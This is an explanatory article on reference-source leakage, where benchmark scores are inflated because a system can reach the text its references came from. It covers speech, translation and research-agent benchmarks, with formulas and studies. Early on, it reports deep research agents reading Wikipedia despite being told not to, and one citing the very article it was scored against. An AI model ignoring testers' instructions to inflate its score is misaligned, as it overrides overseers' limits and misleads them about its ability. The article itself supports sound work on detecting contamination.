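# Reference-source leakage: inflated benchmark scores when a system can reach the text its references came from

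## Where benchmark references come from and what it means for them to leak

Reference-source leakage is a fault in the testing of artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Researchers compare these systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the results. In many benchmarks, the system produces a translation, transcript, answer or article, and its score depends on how closely this output agrees with a reference, a text that the benchmark's makers accept as correct. Writing thousands of references is expensive, so makers often take them from existing material, such as Wikipedia, the free e-books of Project Gutenberg, or articles found through PubMed, a biomedical search engine. If the system under test can reach the same material, it may match the reference without doing the task, and its score will then overstate its ability.

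Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Wiki Live Challenge*, encountered this leakage when testing deep research agents, which search the web over many steps and write up what they find. Each agent wrote an encyclopedia article on a subject, and the researchers compared it with the Wikipedia article on that subject, one of 100 recent "Good Articles" that had passed a review by Wikipedia's editors. For one of the scores, a language model extracted the facts from the Wikipedia article, and a checking model counted how many of them the agent's article also contained. An agent could therefore cover the facts by reading the Wikipedia article instead of doing the research. The researchers told the agents not to read Wikipedia, but several did anyway. About a third of the statements from Perplexity Deep Research cited the Wikipedia article it was being scored against. The researchers removed such statements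 before counting facts. They had also chosen articles created between March 1 and December 1, 2025, which most of the models could not have seen in training, but agents could still find these articles by searching the web.

### Items, references and metrics

A test item is one unit of a benchmark, such as a sentence to translate or a subject to write about. The reference is the answer, translation, transcript or document that testers compare with the system's output. The reference source is the existing corpus, document or machine output from which the benchmark's makers took or made the references. In most benchmarks the reference is a small piece of the source, such as one sentence from a novel, but in *Wiki Live Challenge* it is a whole Wikipedia page.

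A system can reach the source in several ways. The text may be in its training data, which is a form of training contamination (the term also covers test items that appear in the training data). It may be in a retrieval database, a fixed collection of texts that the system looks up while it produces an answer. Or the system may find it on the web during the test, which is search-time contamination. Inflation is the part of a score that would disappear if the system could not reach the reference source. Often only some items have a reachable source, so testers can compare scores on the leaked and clean subsets. *Evaluation of LLMs in Speech is Often Flawed* (Tseng, Parcollet and colleagues, 2025) divided items this way after finding nearly two-thirds of one speech benchmark's evaluation sentences in a common training corpus.

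The metric is the rule that turns the comparison into a number. Many benchmarks use an overlap metric, which counts shared words or characters:

- BLEU, the traditional metric for translation, measures how many of the output's word sequences, from single words up to runs of four, also occur in the reference. It marks down output that is shorter than the reference, and it runs from 0 to 100.
- chrF makes a similar count with sequences of characters, so a word with the wrong ending still earns part of the credit. It combines the share of the output that matches the reference with the share of the reference that the output recovers.
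- ROUGE is a family of metrics for summaries. As *ROUGE* (2004) sets out, they count the units, such as word sequences and word pairs, that a system's summary shares with summaries written by people.
- Word error rate, for speech recognition, is (S + D + I) / N, where S, D and I are the numbers of wrong, missing and extra words in the transcript and N is the number of words in the reference. One wrong word and one missing word in a sentence of twenty give 10%, and lower is better.

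A verbatim copy of the reference gets the best possible score on all of them, however the system came by it.

### Where the texts come from

LibriSpeech, a standard test of speech recognition, holds about 1,000 hours of read English. Its makers took the audio from LibriVox, whose volunteers read public-domain books aloud, and aligned it with Project Gutenberg texts, according to the corpus's download page on OpenSLR, *LibriSpeech ASR corpus*. Every transcript is therefore a passage from a published book. The makers kept each speaker in only one part of the corpus but did not do the same for books. *UserLibri* (2022) points out that 87 books appear in both the training and the test recordings.

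Speech researchers saw this danger before large language models were common. A speech recogniser often includes a language model, which estimates which words are likely to follow one another, and developers used to train it on Gutenberg books too. *MLS* (2020), a multilingual collection of recorded speech, removed from its Gutenberg text any books that overlapped with the test sets. *End-to-end ASR* (2019) explains that text overlapping with untranscribed training audio was removed because the language model might otherwise already contain the correct transcripts.

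Common Voice, run by Mozilla, collects recordings from volunteers who read sentences off a screen. *Common Voice* (Ardila, Branson and colleagues, 2019) reports that for languages with more than 500,000 Wikipedia articles, the first sentences came from Wikipedia, and volunteers could submit others. Smaller languages have also used Wikipedia. *Pashto Common Voice* (2026) reports that organisers extracted about 27,000 sentences from the Pashto Wikipedia, of which about 5,000 passed community review. Ardila and colleagues removed repeated sentences and kept each speaker in one part of the data. These precautions address overlap within the corpus but have no effect on a model trained on Wikipedia.

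In medicine, *PubMedQA* (Jin, Dhingra and colleagues, 2019) took questions from the titles of research articles and answers from the conclusions of the same articles' abstracts. *Clinfo.ai* (2023) describes a similar set made from systematic reviews, which gather the existing studies on one question. Benchmarks of survey writing use whole published surveys as references, and Wang and colleagues name ReportBench as one such benchmark. The last rows of the table concern FLORES, a translation benchmark. Goyal, Gao and colleagues paid for new translations for it, as described in *The FLORES-101 Evaluation Benchmark for Low-Resource and Multilingual Machine Translation* (2021).

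| Benchmark | Task | Reference | Reference source |
|---|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech | Transcribe English speech | Passage that the speaker read | Project Gutenberg books |
| Common Voice | Transcribe speech in many languages | Sentence that the speaker read | Wikipedia for many sentences, volunteers for others |
| PubMedQA | Answer a research question | Yes, no or maybe; the abstract's conclusion as long answer | PubMed abstracts |
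| Clinfo.ai question set | Answer a medical question | Lightly edited results and conclusions | PubMed abstracts of reviews |
| ReportBench | Write a survey | Survey paper | Published surveys |
| Wiki Live Challenge | Write an encyclopedia article | Wikipedia article | Wikipedia |
| FLORES, out of English | Translate a sentence | Commissioned translation | None on the web before release |
| FLORES, into English | Translate a sentence | Original English sentence | Wikinews, Wikijunior, Wikivoyage |

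### Why FLORES is different, in one direction

Goyal and colleagues selected 3,001 English sentences, about a third each from Wikinews, Wikijunior (non-fiction for children) and the travel guide Wikivoyage, all sister projects of Wikipedia. Professionals then translated them into 101 languages. *No Language Left Behind* (2022) kept the same three sources and extended the set to 204 languages. The current version is called FLORES+, according to *Languages Still Left Behind* (2025).

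The makers published the web address of every sentence's source page, but this is mostly harmless for translation out of English. A system translating an English sentence into Zulu can find that sentence and some context on the Wikivoyage page, but not the Zulu reference. When a system translates between two languages other than English, such as from Xhosa into Zulu, the page supplies an English version that may help with the meaning but doesn't contain the Zulu wording.

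For translation into English, however, the reference is the original sentence from the web. *From LLM to NMT* (2024) raises this concern even for the part of FLORES-200 whose translations were kept private, because the English came from Wikipedia and language models have almost certainly trained on Wikipedia. The sentences actually came from the three sister sites, which a given model has probably trained on, though this is less certain. The concern still holds, because keeping the translations private does not hide English references that were already public.

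Commissioned references can also be copied from an undisclosed source. Goyal and colleagues found that some translators had copied the output of public translation engines, against instructions. If those translations had stayed in, an engine could have scored high because the references were its own output. The researchers compared each translation with the engines' output, using a variant of BLEU. If two engines covered the language, they flagged any sentence that scored above 50 against one engine and more than 20 points lower against the other. If only one engine covered it, they flagged any sentence that scored above 50. They sent a language back to the translators if more than 10% of its sentences were flagged. In all, 45 languages needed re-translation, for copying or other faults.

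Once a benchmark's makers release its reference translations, a model can learn them. *When Flores Bloomz Wrong* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines Bloomz, a multilingual model whose training data included FLORES. On FLORES, Bloomz reached BLEU scores of 40 to 90 when translating into eight languages, including Malayalam, Odia and Tamil. On two other collections of text, it scored close to zero from English into those three, so it could not really translate into them. Its FLORES scores were even above 10 for a few target languages when the input was in Ewe or Maori, neither of which it had been trained on. Tan and colleagues infer that the inflation comes from memory of the target-side text, which serves as the reference.

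### When access counts as leakage

Answer leakage is the narrow case in which a system receives the test question together with its answer, for instance because the benchmark's files were in its training data. Access to the source text is less direct. A Gutenberg novel contains every word of a LibriSpeech transcript, but nothing in the novel marks the passage as a test item, and the system still has to match the recording to the passage. Deleting every copy of the benchmark from the training data also does not remove the novel.

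Some access to reference sources is legitimate, as when a benchmark tests whether a system can look things up. In PubMedQA, whether the system may read an abstract's conclusion depends on the setting. One question is whether statins before a heart operation reduce atrial fibrillation afterwards. In the main setting, which Jin and colleagues call "reasoning-required", the system receives the abstract without its conclusion. It can read that 16% of patients on statins developed the condition, against 33% of the others, and must work out that the answer is yes. In their "reasoning-free" setting, the system is given the conclusion and only has to classify it as yes, no or maybe. If an agent taking the main test looks up the abstract on PubMed, it reads that conclusion too, and its answer is no longer evidence that it can reason from results.

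Whether access to the reference text is leakage depends on what someone claims the score measures. In *Clinfo.ai*, the system under test searches the medical literature, and the reference answers come almost word for word from published reviews. Finding those reviews is legitimate if the claim is that the system helps doctors find published answers, but it is leakage if the claim is that the system can weigh the primary studies and reach its own conclusion, because it can take the conclusion from the review.

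Whether knowing the reference text counts as leakage depends on what the score is claimed to show. For a product that captions recordings of Gutenberg books, that knowledge is a real advantage, just as a typist who has read *Emma* will make fewer mistakes in transcribing it. But researchers usually quote LibriSpeech results as evidence about speech recognition in general, which includes meetings and telephone calls whose words nobody has published, and knowing the books doesn't help with those. This standard is less arbitrary than it looks, because the claim can be checked against how people use the score. The claim does have to be explicit, though. A score on a lookup benchmark also drops when testers remove the documents, and without a stated claim, readers can't tell whether the drop reveals a fault in the test or only shows how the system performs without the documents it is meant to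 use.

### Copies of the source

Even if testers block the original page, its text may still be available elsewhere. *Wikipedia Text Reuse* (Alshomary, Völske and colleagues, 2018) compared 4.2 million English Wikipedia articles with 591 million web pages, a 10% sample of the public Common Crawl archive. That was far too many pages to compare one by one with every article, so the researchers first gave each passage a short code, computed so that similar passages tend to share it, and discarded every pair of documents without a code in common. They ranked the remaining pairs by shared vocabulary, giving more weight to rare words. In the promising pairs, they looked for matching runs of three words and joined neighbouring matches into longer spans, which finds some reworded passages as well as exact copies.

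They found 1.6 million cases of reuse on 4,898 websites. The average case was 252 words long, and in nearly all cases the copied text made up more than 90% of the page's main content. On 94% of the pages, the word "Wikipedia" did not appear.

Each of the 1.6 million cases is a pair of matching passages, and the pages involved number only about 15,000, so a typical page must match many articles. This is probably partly because Wikipedia articles share stock wording. Its entries on Polish villages, for example, are nearly identical, so one copied entry can match many others. The count also misses some reuse. The first stage of the search had a recall of 0.66 in a trial, so it missed about a third of the known reuse, and nine-tenths of the crawl was outside the sample. Alshomary and colleagues roughly extrapolate that perhaps 600,000 sites across the whole web share passages with Wikipedia.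 They assumed that the sites had copied from Wikipedia and that the reverse was rare, but the direction doesn't matter for leakage, since either way the reference is available at a second address.

Those sites are a small share of the web, well under 1% of the sites in the sample. But an agent is more likely to find them than if it picked pages at random, because it searches for the subject the copies cover. The copies usually rank below Wikipedia in search results, so blocking Wikipedia moves them up. The leakage rates in *Wiki Live Challenge* would not include these cases, because Wang and colleagues counted statements that cited the Wikipedia page, and an agent that had read a copy would cite the copy. Their articles were less than ten months old when they collected the reference pages, which left less time for copies to spread, and it is unknown how many existed. A filter that looks for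 Wikipedia's address or name would let most copies through, so testers who want to block them have to search for the article's wording.

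## How matching the source raises a score

The inflation from a leak depends on how many items leak and how much the system gains on each of them. Suppose that a benchmark scores every item and reports the average, and that a share p of the items leaks. On those items the system averages S1 with access to the reference source and would average S0 without it. On the rest it averages C either way. Its reported score is pS1 + (1 − p)C, and without access it would be pS0 + (1 − p)C. Subtracting the second from the first removes C:

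inflation = p(S1 − S0)

Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, and a system can reach the source text of the references for 200 of them. If it answers 60% of those 200 correctly without the source text and 90% with it, access raises its overall score by 0.2 × 30, or 6 percentage points, however well it does on the other 800.

A much smaller leak can reverse a ranking. Suppose system A answers 710 of the 1,000 questions correctly and system B would answer 700 without access to any sources. If B can reach the source of 50 questions, it answers 49 of them correctly instead of 35, so its total rises to 714 and it overtakes A. A leak reverses a ranking whenever p(S1 − S0) exceeds the true gap between the systems. Here the gap is one point and S1 − S0 is 28 points, so 36 leaked questions would have been enough.

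A large p can also have no effect if access doesn't help. Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*, searched the training data of two families of language models for text from 13 benchmarks. The search flagged up to about half of the items in COPA and SIQA, two tests of everyday reasoning, as contaminated, but the researchers found no meaningful effect on scores. For Big Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, they estimated that contamination raised the largest Llama model's score by 25 points.

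Estimates like these are uncertain because nobody observes S0 for a system that has already had access. Singh and colleagues subtract the score on the clean subset from the score on the whole benchmark, which gives p(S1 − C). This equals the inflation only if the leaked items would have been as hard as the clean ones without the leak. If easy items leak more often, the estimate is too high by p(S0 − C). For each model and benchmark, the researchers also chose the cut-off for calling an item contaminated that made the effect stand out most clearly from noise, which probably raises their estimates.

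### Why the formula is approximate for BLEU

The formula is exact for accuracy, and for any other score that is a plain average over items. Corpus BLEU, the usual way of reporting BLEU, is not such an average. As *A Study in Improving BLEU Reference Coverage with Diverse Automatic Paraphrasing* (2020) explains, it pools the counts from all the sentences before computing anything:

BLEU = BP × (q1 × q2 × q3 × q4)^(1/4)

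Here q1 to q4 are the shares of the output's single words, pairs, triples and four-word sequences that match the reference. A sequence can't match more often than it occurs in the reference. BP is the brevity penalty, which is 1 unless the output is shorter than the reference. The result is usually multiplied by 100.

Pooling gives long sentences more weight. *Sentence-level Aggregation of Lexical Metrics Correlates Stronger with Human Judgements* (Cavalin, Domingues and Pinhanez, 2024) shows this with a simplified BLEU that has one ratio, matches divided by words. The pooled ratio equals the average of the sentences' ratios, weighted by their word counts. For example, a test set might have nine sentences of 10 words and one of 60, with half the words matching in each. If the system copies the reference for the long sentence, the copied share p is 10% by sentences but 40% by words. The pooled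 ratio then rises by 20 points, while a plain average would rise by 5.

Cavalin and colleagues also report that corpus BLEU and average sentence BLEU correlated at only 0.48 across 492 system outputs. That figure is doubtful because, in the same experiment, corpus BLEU correlated at only 0.53 with its own average over random resamples of the test set, and those two values should be nearly equal.

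Multiplying the four shares together causes a further, smaller error. Suppose all sentences are the same length and a system without access matches 60% of single words, 35% of pairs, 22% of triples and 14% of four-word sequences. Its BLEU is 28.4. If it copies the references for a typical tenth of the sentences, the shares rise to 64%, 41.5%, 29.8% and 22.6%, and BLEU rises to 36.6. The gain is 8.2 points, but the formula predicts 0.1 × (100 − 28.4), or 7.2. The formula is therefore good for a rough estimate with BLEU, provided p is measured in words.

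### One sentence, three translations

Suppose the reference is "The old bridge was closed to traffic after the flood in March". The table shows scores for three possible translations of the same original, with capitals and punctuation ignored. All have twelve words, like the reference, so there is no brevity penalty.

| Translation | Single words | Pairs | Triples | Fours | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
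| The old bridge was shut to traffic after the flood in March | 11/12 | 9/11 | 7/10 | 5/9 | 73.5 |
| The old bridge was opened to traffic after the flood in March | 11/12 | 9/11 | 7/10 | 5/9 | 73.5 |
| Following the March floods, vehicles could no longer use the old bridge | 5/12 | 2/11 | 1/10 | 0/9 | 14.3 |

A human judge would probably rate the "shut" and "vehicles" versions about equally, since both convey what happened, but their BLEU scores differ by 59 points. The "vehicles" version shares no four-word sequence with the reference. That would make its score zero, but SacreBLEU, the standard software for computing BLEU, counts half a match in such cases. The "opened" version reverses the meaning but gets the same score as the "shut" version.

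BLEU has the same weakness on real sentences. *Polly Want a Cracker* (2019) scored sentences against a question about hiring two private detectives to spy on each other. A rewording about hiring "two private eyes" scored in the same BLEU range, 20 to 25, as "what would happen if earth collided with a black hole?"

As a result, leakage makes S1 − S0 large even for a system that already translates well. A system that would have written the "vehicles" version gains 86 points by reproducing the reference, even though its translation is no better. On a multiple-choice test, by contrast, a system gains nothing from access to a question it would have answered correctly anyway.

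Freitag, Grangier and Caswell (2020), in *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent*, measured how much BLEU scores depend on the wording of the references. They had linguists reword the references for a 2019 English–German news test as much as possible without changing the meaning. Human raters scored the original references 85.3 out of 100 for accuracy and the reworded ones 81.8. The same output from Facebook's system, which human judges had ranked first in that year's competition, scored 43.6 BLEU against the original references and 15.1 against the reworded ones.

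Even the best systems therefore had more than 50 points to gain from verbatim copying. The seven submissions that judges liked most scored between 42.4 and 46.0 BLEU against the original references. By the formula, the lowest-scoring of them would have overtaken the highest-scoring by copying the references for slightly more than one sentence in sixteen.

### Which metrics are more exposed

BLEU is among the most exposed metrics, because changing one word can break up to four of the four-word sequences it counts. chrF is somewhat less exposed, because it gives partial credit for similar words. A translation made without copying therefore tends to score higher to begin with and has less to gain from copying. Word error rate also depends entirely on wording, but a recording has more or less one correct transcript, so a good speech recogniser's output is already close to the reference, and a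 recogniser with an error rate of 4% can gain at most 4 points.

Learned metrics, such as COMET and MetricX, are neural networks trained on human ratings of translations. They respond more to meaning than chrF does. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) illustrates this with an experiment that kept each translation fixed and replaced its reference. chrF fell by 27 points on average when the new reference was a neighbouring sentence from the same document, with a different meaning, and by 40 when it was a translation of the right sentence into the wrong language. MetricX fell more for the wrong meaning (7.1 points on its own scale) than for the wrong language (0.8).

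Learned metrics are still partly sensitive to wording. *ACES* (2023), a collection of test cases for translation metrics, tests whether a metric scores a correct translation above a faulty one. Metrics that use a reference succeeded much more often when the correct translation repeated the reference's word than when it used a synonym.

Some metrics don't use a reference and compare the translation only with the original text. Matching the reference earns nothing with these metrics, although a copied translation still scores well if it is good. Large language models can judge translations this way too, but *M-GATE* (2026) warns that they tend to favour their own output and are least reliable in languages with little data. Testers also have reasons to keep metrics that use references. Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation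 Systems*, report that language-model judges were best at ranking whole systems, but three older reference-based metrics, including chrF, came closest to human ratings of individual passages.

### Why a BLEU gain alone is not proof

If BLEU rises and human ratings don't, the system may have copied, but it can also have moved closer to the references by adopting their style. Human translators often keep the word order of the original, and a system trained only on their translations learns to do the same. Freitag and colleagues compared such a system with one that added a step to make the German more natural. Human raters preferred the more natural output, by 86.1 to 84.5, but it scored 34.6 BLEU against the standard references, while the system without that step scored 39.4. Leakage is a very unlikely explanation for the gap, since the researchers trained both systems on a 2014 dataset and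 tested them on news from 2019.

Human or meaning-based scores can also stay flat because they are already near their maximum, or because the testers rated too few sentences to detect a real improvement.

Copying can even raise BLEU while lowering quality, because a strong system that copies a flawed reference also copies its errors. Kim and colleagues looked at translation competitions in which experts had marked errors in both the human references and the systems' output. In 2024, the best system beat the human reference in all three language pairs. Across nine pairs from 2022 to 2024, between 19% and 87% of the reference passages contained at least one marked error.

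A rise in a meaning-based score can also come from leakage, because most references are good translations. In *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation*, Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues (2025) deliberately put test translations into a model's training data, and MetricX improved along with BLEU.

### The Cantonese translation study

In *Low-Resource NMT* (Mak and Lee, 2021), the gain on one source is far larger than on the others. Mak and Lee built a system to translate standard written Chinese into written Cantonese, which many people in Hong Kong use online. The two share a script but differ in many common words and in some word order. Existing collections had only about 28,000 sentence pairs. Mak and Lee found 72,693 more by pairing articles on the same subject in the Chinese and Cantonese Wikipedias. A neural network turned each sentence into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and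 they kept pairs whose numbers were very similar (at least 0.93 on a scale up to 1). They dropped pairs with identical sides, then set aside 1,500 pairs for testing and another 1,500 for validation.

They trained one system without the Wikipedia pairs and one with them, and tested both on eight test sets. They also scored the Chinese originals as translations, which shows how similar the two sides of each test set already were.

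| Test set | Sentences | Chinese copied unchanged | Trained without Wikipedia pairs | Trained with them | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 1,500 | 63.18 | 43.99 | 81.70 | 37.71 |
| Course essays (ILC Cantonese Program) | 45 | 35.23 | 57.47 | 63.38 | 5.91 |
| Television (Lee's Parallel Corpus) | 823 | 36.03 | 53.22 | 58.43 | 5.21 |
| Short films and council meetings (Dependency Treebank) | 101 | 17.13 | 28.15 | 32.14 | 3.99 |
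| Hong Kong Storybooks | 66 | 19.08 | 50.74 | 51.99 | 1.25 |
| Storytelling recordings | 506 | 28.37 | 52.64 | 53.80 | 1.16 |
| Conversations (Kaifang Cidian) | 1,083 | 11.64 | 42.93 | 43.81 | 0.88 |
| Conversations (Tatoeba) | 254 | 21.79 | 52.77 | 53.09 | 0.32 |

The seven other sets did not come from Wikipedia, so their average gain of 2.7 points probably reflects a real improvement in translation. The individual gains on three of these sets are uncertain because each has about 100 sentences or fewer, but the gain of 5.2 on television subtitles was measured on 823 sentences.

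Subtracting this average from the Wikipedia gain leaves 35.0 points. This is a difference in differences, the gain where leakage is suspected minus the gain where it is not. It measures inflation only if, without leakage, the new data would have helped equally on all eight sets. Researchers can make the same comparison between languages.

That assumption is clearly wrong here. Copying the Chinese unchanged scores 63.18 on the Wikipedia set, well above the 43.99 of the system trained without Wikipedia pairs. The mining method had picked out sentences that were nearly the same in both languages, and that system, trained mostly on conversation, television and stories, changed too much. A system could gain 19 points by learning to leave encyclopedic sentences mostly unchanged, without having seen any test reference. Among the other sets, the two that gained most, the essays and the television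 subtitles, are also the two where the copied Chinese scored highest, which fits this explanation fairly well. Mak and Lee attribute the high Wikipedia scores to the similarity of the paired sentences, and say that a larger gain is expected when the training set includes Wikipedia data.

The inflation formula gives another reason to doubt that leakage explains most of the 35 points. With only the average gain of 2.7 points on Wikipedia, the system would have scored about 46.7. To add another 35 points through verbatim copying alone, it would have had to reproduce about two-thirds of the references (35 / (100 − 46.7) ≈ 0.66). That is implausible because it had not trained on the test pairs.

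Some leakage is still possible. Mak and Lee kept only one pair for each Chinese sentence, but Wikipedia's stock wording makes near-duplicates between the training and test pairs likely, and they describe no check for them. They also split the data by sentence pair rather than by article, so the system may have trained on the sentences surrounding a test sentence. The 35 points therefore combine familiarity with Wikipedia's style, practice at making small changes, and perhaps some remembered text. To separate these, Mak and Lee would have needed a second Wikipedia test set from articles not used in training.

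## When the source text is in the model's training data

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the text so far. Training adjusts the model so that the token that actually comes next in the training text becomes slightly more probable. Training on a Jane Austen novel makes prose of that period more probable in general, but it also favours the novel's own sentences over equally good alternatives. After "It is a truth universally", a model trained without Austen's text would spread the probability over "accepted", "recognised" and similar words, while a model trained on *Pride and Prejudice* gives most of it to "acknowledged". If a benchmark uses that sentence as a reference, the bias towards its exact wording can inflate the model's score.

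Training on complete test items also connects each question with its answer. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) calls this "input-and-label" contamination and separates it from "input" contamination. *NLP Evaluation in trouble* (2023) separates raw text from annotations, and treats exposure to the annotations as the most harmful kind. These terms fit benchmarks in which annotators add labels to existing text, such as a Wikipedia paragraph. In LibriSpeech the existing text is itself the answer, so a model trained on Project Gutenberg has seen the answers without the audio.

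### Two speech benchmarks in the Pile

Tseng and colleagues measured how much of LibriSpeech and Common Voice appears in the Pile, a public collection of text used to train many language models. LibriSpeech's metadata names the book behind each recording, and the 11,126 utterances in its evaluation sets come from 210 books. The researchers searched the Pile's Gutenberg section for near-duplicates of these books and checked candidate matches by hand. The Pile contained the books behind 6,873 of the utterances, or 62%. Some copies differed slightly from the LibriSpeech text, such as "in silks" for "in coloured silks".

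Researchers searched Wikipedia for each sentence in the English part of Common Voice, then looked in the Pile for an article with the same title as the matching Wikipedia article. They traced 10,388 of 32,796 utterances (32%) to the Pile this way. The search missed sentences with small changes of wording, so the true share may be higher. It may also have counted a few sentences wrongly, because the Pile's older copy of an article may lack a sentence found in the current one.

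Like the Pile, several public training collections, including RedPajama and Dolma, contain Gutenberg books. Meta's first Llama model trained on each Gutenberg book about twice. The evidence is weaker for closed models. *Can Large Language Models Reliably Correct Errors in Low-Resource ASR?* (2026) cites an earlier test that found signs of LibriSpeech in GPT-4's training data, but warns that such tests are unreliable on models that block verbatim reproduction of training text. The paper instead introduces a new West Frisian speech test built from unpublished text.

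### Perplexity and the missing baseline

To see whether this exposure had any effect, Tseng and colleagues measured perplexity, which expresses how improbable a model finds a text:

perplexity = e^NLL, where NLL = −(sum of the log probabilities of all tokens) / (number of words)

A model that gave each word in a text a probability of 1/100 would have a perplexity of 100 on that text, as if it were choosing among 100 equally likely words each time. Perplexity would fall to 1 if the model predicted every word correctly and with certainty. A model's perplexity should be unusually low on a sentence it has memorised.

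The researchers first measured the perplexity of Pythia, a family of open models trained on the Pile. It was slightly lower on the leaked LibriSpeech sentences than on the others, but the leaked sentences were probably just more predictable. Simple n-gram models, which predict the next token from counts of short sequences, also predicted them better, although their training text contained none of the evaluation sentences. The Pythia comparison therefore could not show whether contamination had any additional effect. The estimates by Singh and colleagues have the same weakness.

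### Models trained with and without the books

Tseng and colleagues therefore trained pairs of models that differed only in whether their training data included the 82 LibriSpeech books missing from the Pile. Both models in a pair trained for the same number of steps. The models had 1.4, 2.8 or 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 15 to 60 billion tokens. Below, "leaked" sentences are those from the 82 books. The other LibriSpeech sentences serve as a control, because both models in a pair had the same access to them.

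The contaminated model always had significantly lower perplexity on the leaked sentences. In one pair it was 123.84, against 126.34 for the clean model. That small difference makes each word about 2% more probable on average, and a twenty-word sentence about one and a half times as probable. The effect was largest in the largest model, which had 1.4 billion parameters. After it trained on the books twice, its perplexity fell by 4.7 on the leaked sentences and by only 0.8 on the others.

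To test whether the extra books helped simply by being old books, the researchers trained another 1.4-billion-parameter model with 82 random books from LibriSpeech's training set in place of the leaked ones. Perplexity on the leaked sentences fell by only 0.6, so most of the effect came from those sentences themselves.

Tseng and colleagues found that more training data did not visibly dilute the effect between 15 and 60 billion tokens. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) did find dilution over a higher range in *Hubble*. They inserted passages from Gutenberg, Wikipedia and other sources into training data, choosing at random which passages to insert and how often, up to 256 times. Models with 1 and 8 billion parameters memorised the same passages less well when the corpus had 500 billion tokens instead of 100 billion. Models could also forget passages that appeared only early in training.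 The *Hubble* result is probably the better guide to current models, which train on trillions of tokens. Tseng and colleagues could easily have missed a modest dilution of such a small effect.

### From perplexity to error rates

Tseng and colleagues then built speech recognisers from the paired models. In each, an existing speech encoder turned the audio into numbers, and a small trained component passed these to the language model, which wrote the transcript. They trained one version to write ordinary punctuated text and scored it by character error rate, which is word error rate computed on characters. They trained another to write lowercase text without punctuation and scored it by word error rate. The table shows how the results changed when the contaminated 6.9-billion-parameter model replaced the clean one. Negative numbers are improvements, and each figure is based on averages over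 five runs.

| Evaluation set | Perplexity (punctuated), leaked | Perplexity (punctuated), other | Character error rate, leaked | Character error rate, other | Word error rate, leaked | Word error rate, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dev-clean | −0.007 | +0.008 | +0.05 | +0.01 | +0.18 | −0.51 |
| dev-other | −0.024 | +0.008 | −0.40 | −0.57 | −0.58 | −0.38 |
| test-clean | −0.007 | +0.011 | −0.33 | −0.04 | −0.44 | −0.35 |
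| test-other | −0.006 | +0.008 | −0.09 | +0.07 | +0.12 | +0.01 |

Perplexity fell on the leaked sentences in all four sets and rose on the others, but the error rates did not follow this pattern. Word error rate fell by an average of 0.18 points on the leaked sentences and 0.31 on the others, the opposite of what leakage would cause. Character error rate fell by 0.19 points on the leaked sentences and 0.13 on the others. These two gaps are about a tenth of a point in opposite directions, while single sets moved by as much as half a point on sentences to which the models had equal exposure, so any inflation was too small to detect.

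This result may not hold for every recogniser that uses a language model. The experiment used one copy of each book and models trained on 30 billion tokens, and a larger model trained on more copies might gain more. But the result does mean that the 62% figure can't be treated as an estimate of inflation.

### One side of a translation, or both

Translation offers a cleaner test of what kind of exposure matters, because researchers can add the original sentence, its reference translation, or both to the training data. Kocyigit and colleagues did this with test sets from the 2023 WMT translation competition. They searched their training data for the test sentences and dropped the roughly 10% of test items for which at least 70% of the tokens in either the original or the reference already appeared there. They then trained clean models with 1 and 8 billion parameters on 325 billion tokens,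 mostly English and other single-language text, with 5% translated pairs.

To avoid training each contaminated model from scratch, the researchers resumed training from a partly trained copy of the clean model and inserted test sentences into the remaining data. They inserted each sentence 1, 10 or 100 times, either around a single point (after 30%, 60% or 90% of training) or at random between 30% and 90%. The paired version had the same format as the test, with the name of the language before each sentence.

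The table gives the change in BLEU relative to the clean model, averaged over 13 language pairs, when the insertion came 90% of the way through training.

| Copies | 1B, original only | 1B, translation only | 1B, paired | 8B, original only | 8B, translation only | 8B, paired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.2 | +0.1 | +1.1 | −0.2 | −0.1 | +2.0 |
| 10 | +0.1 | +0.4 | +3.4 | −0.2 | +0.5 | +8.0 |
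| 100 | +0.1 | +0.6 | +5.2 | −0.3 | +1.1 | +14.6 |

Training on original sentences paired with their reference translations inflated scores by far the most. With 100 copies of the pairs, the 8-billion-parameter model's English-to-Czech score rose from 22.7 to 44.9, and gains across all conditions reached 30 points. Training on the reference translations alone, the closest match to having a reference source in the training data, raised scores by about a point at most on average. Training on the original sentences alone produced no consistent gain.

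A model could improve because the inserted pairs are good examples of translation, so Kocyigit and colleagues also tested on WMT's 2024 sets, which they had not inserted. For the five language pairs with scores from both years, inserting 100 copies of each source text with its translation raised the 8-billion-parameter model's BLEU by an average of 13.8 points on the 2023 sets and 2.9 on the 2024 sets, so most of the 2023 gain was inflation. Inserting the translations alone raised BLEU by an average of 0.9 points on both years' sets, which shows no sign of inflation. These small averages are uncertain because the researchers trained only one model of each size, with one ordering of the data, and scores on single language pairs also varied between checkpoints.

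Having both the source text and its translation in the training data can raise scores even when the two are not next to each other. When the researchers inserted them as separate texts, with no label linking them, scores rose more than with the translation alone but less than with formatted pairs. This matters because test sets are often on the web as two files, one for each language.

The effect also depended on when the copies appeared in training. For German to English, inserting 100 paired copies early raised the score to about 70 BLEU, but it had fallen to about 40 some 100,000 training steps later. Inserting them later gave a lower peak but a larger gain at the end of training. Spreading them throughout training generally gave the largest final gain, and is also the most realistic case, since developers usually shuffle their data. The copies also raised scores only when the model had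 some knowledge of the language. Even 100 copies of FLORES test pairs had almost no effect for Wolof, Yoruba and Achinese, which the researchers had otherwise left out of the training data.

Before adding contamination of their own, Kocyigit and colleagues found that most contaminated items had only the source or only the reference in the training data. The few items with both were mostly simple or stock sentences, such as a line about a privacy policy. Such natural overlap probably inflates translation scores very little. The greater risk is training data that includes the test set itself, as Bloomz's did with FLORES.

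### Complete test items in recent models

Whole test sets still get into training data. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested four public base models, which have not had the later training that turns models into assistants. They gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after its answer. Some models went on to write further questions from the same test set, in order and with the answers, although none of these were in the prompt. One output reproduced the misspelling "examble" from a programming problem.

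The researchers defined levels of matching according to how much of an item the model had to reproduce:

- L1 requires the full question.
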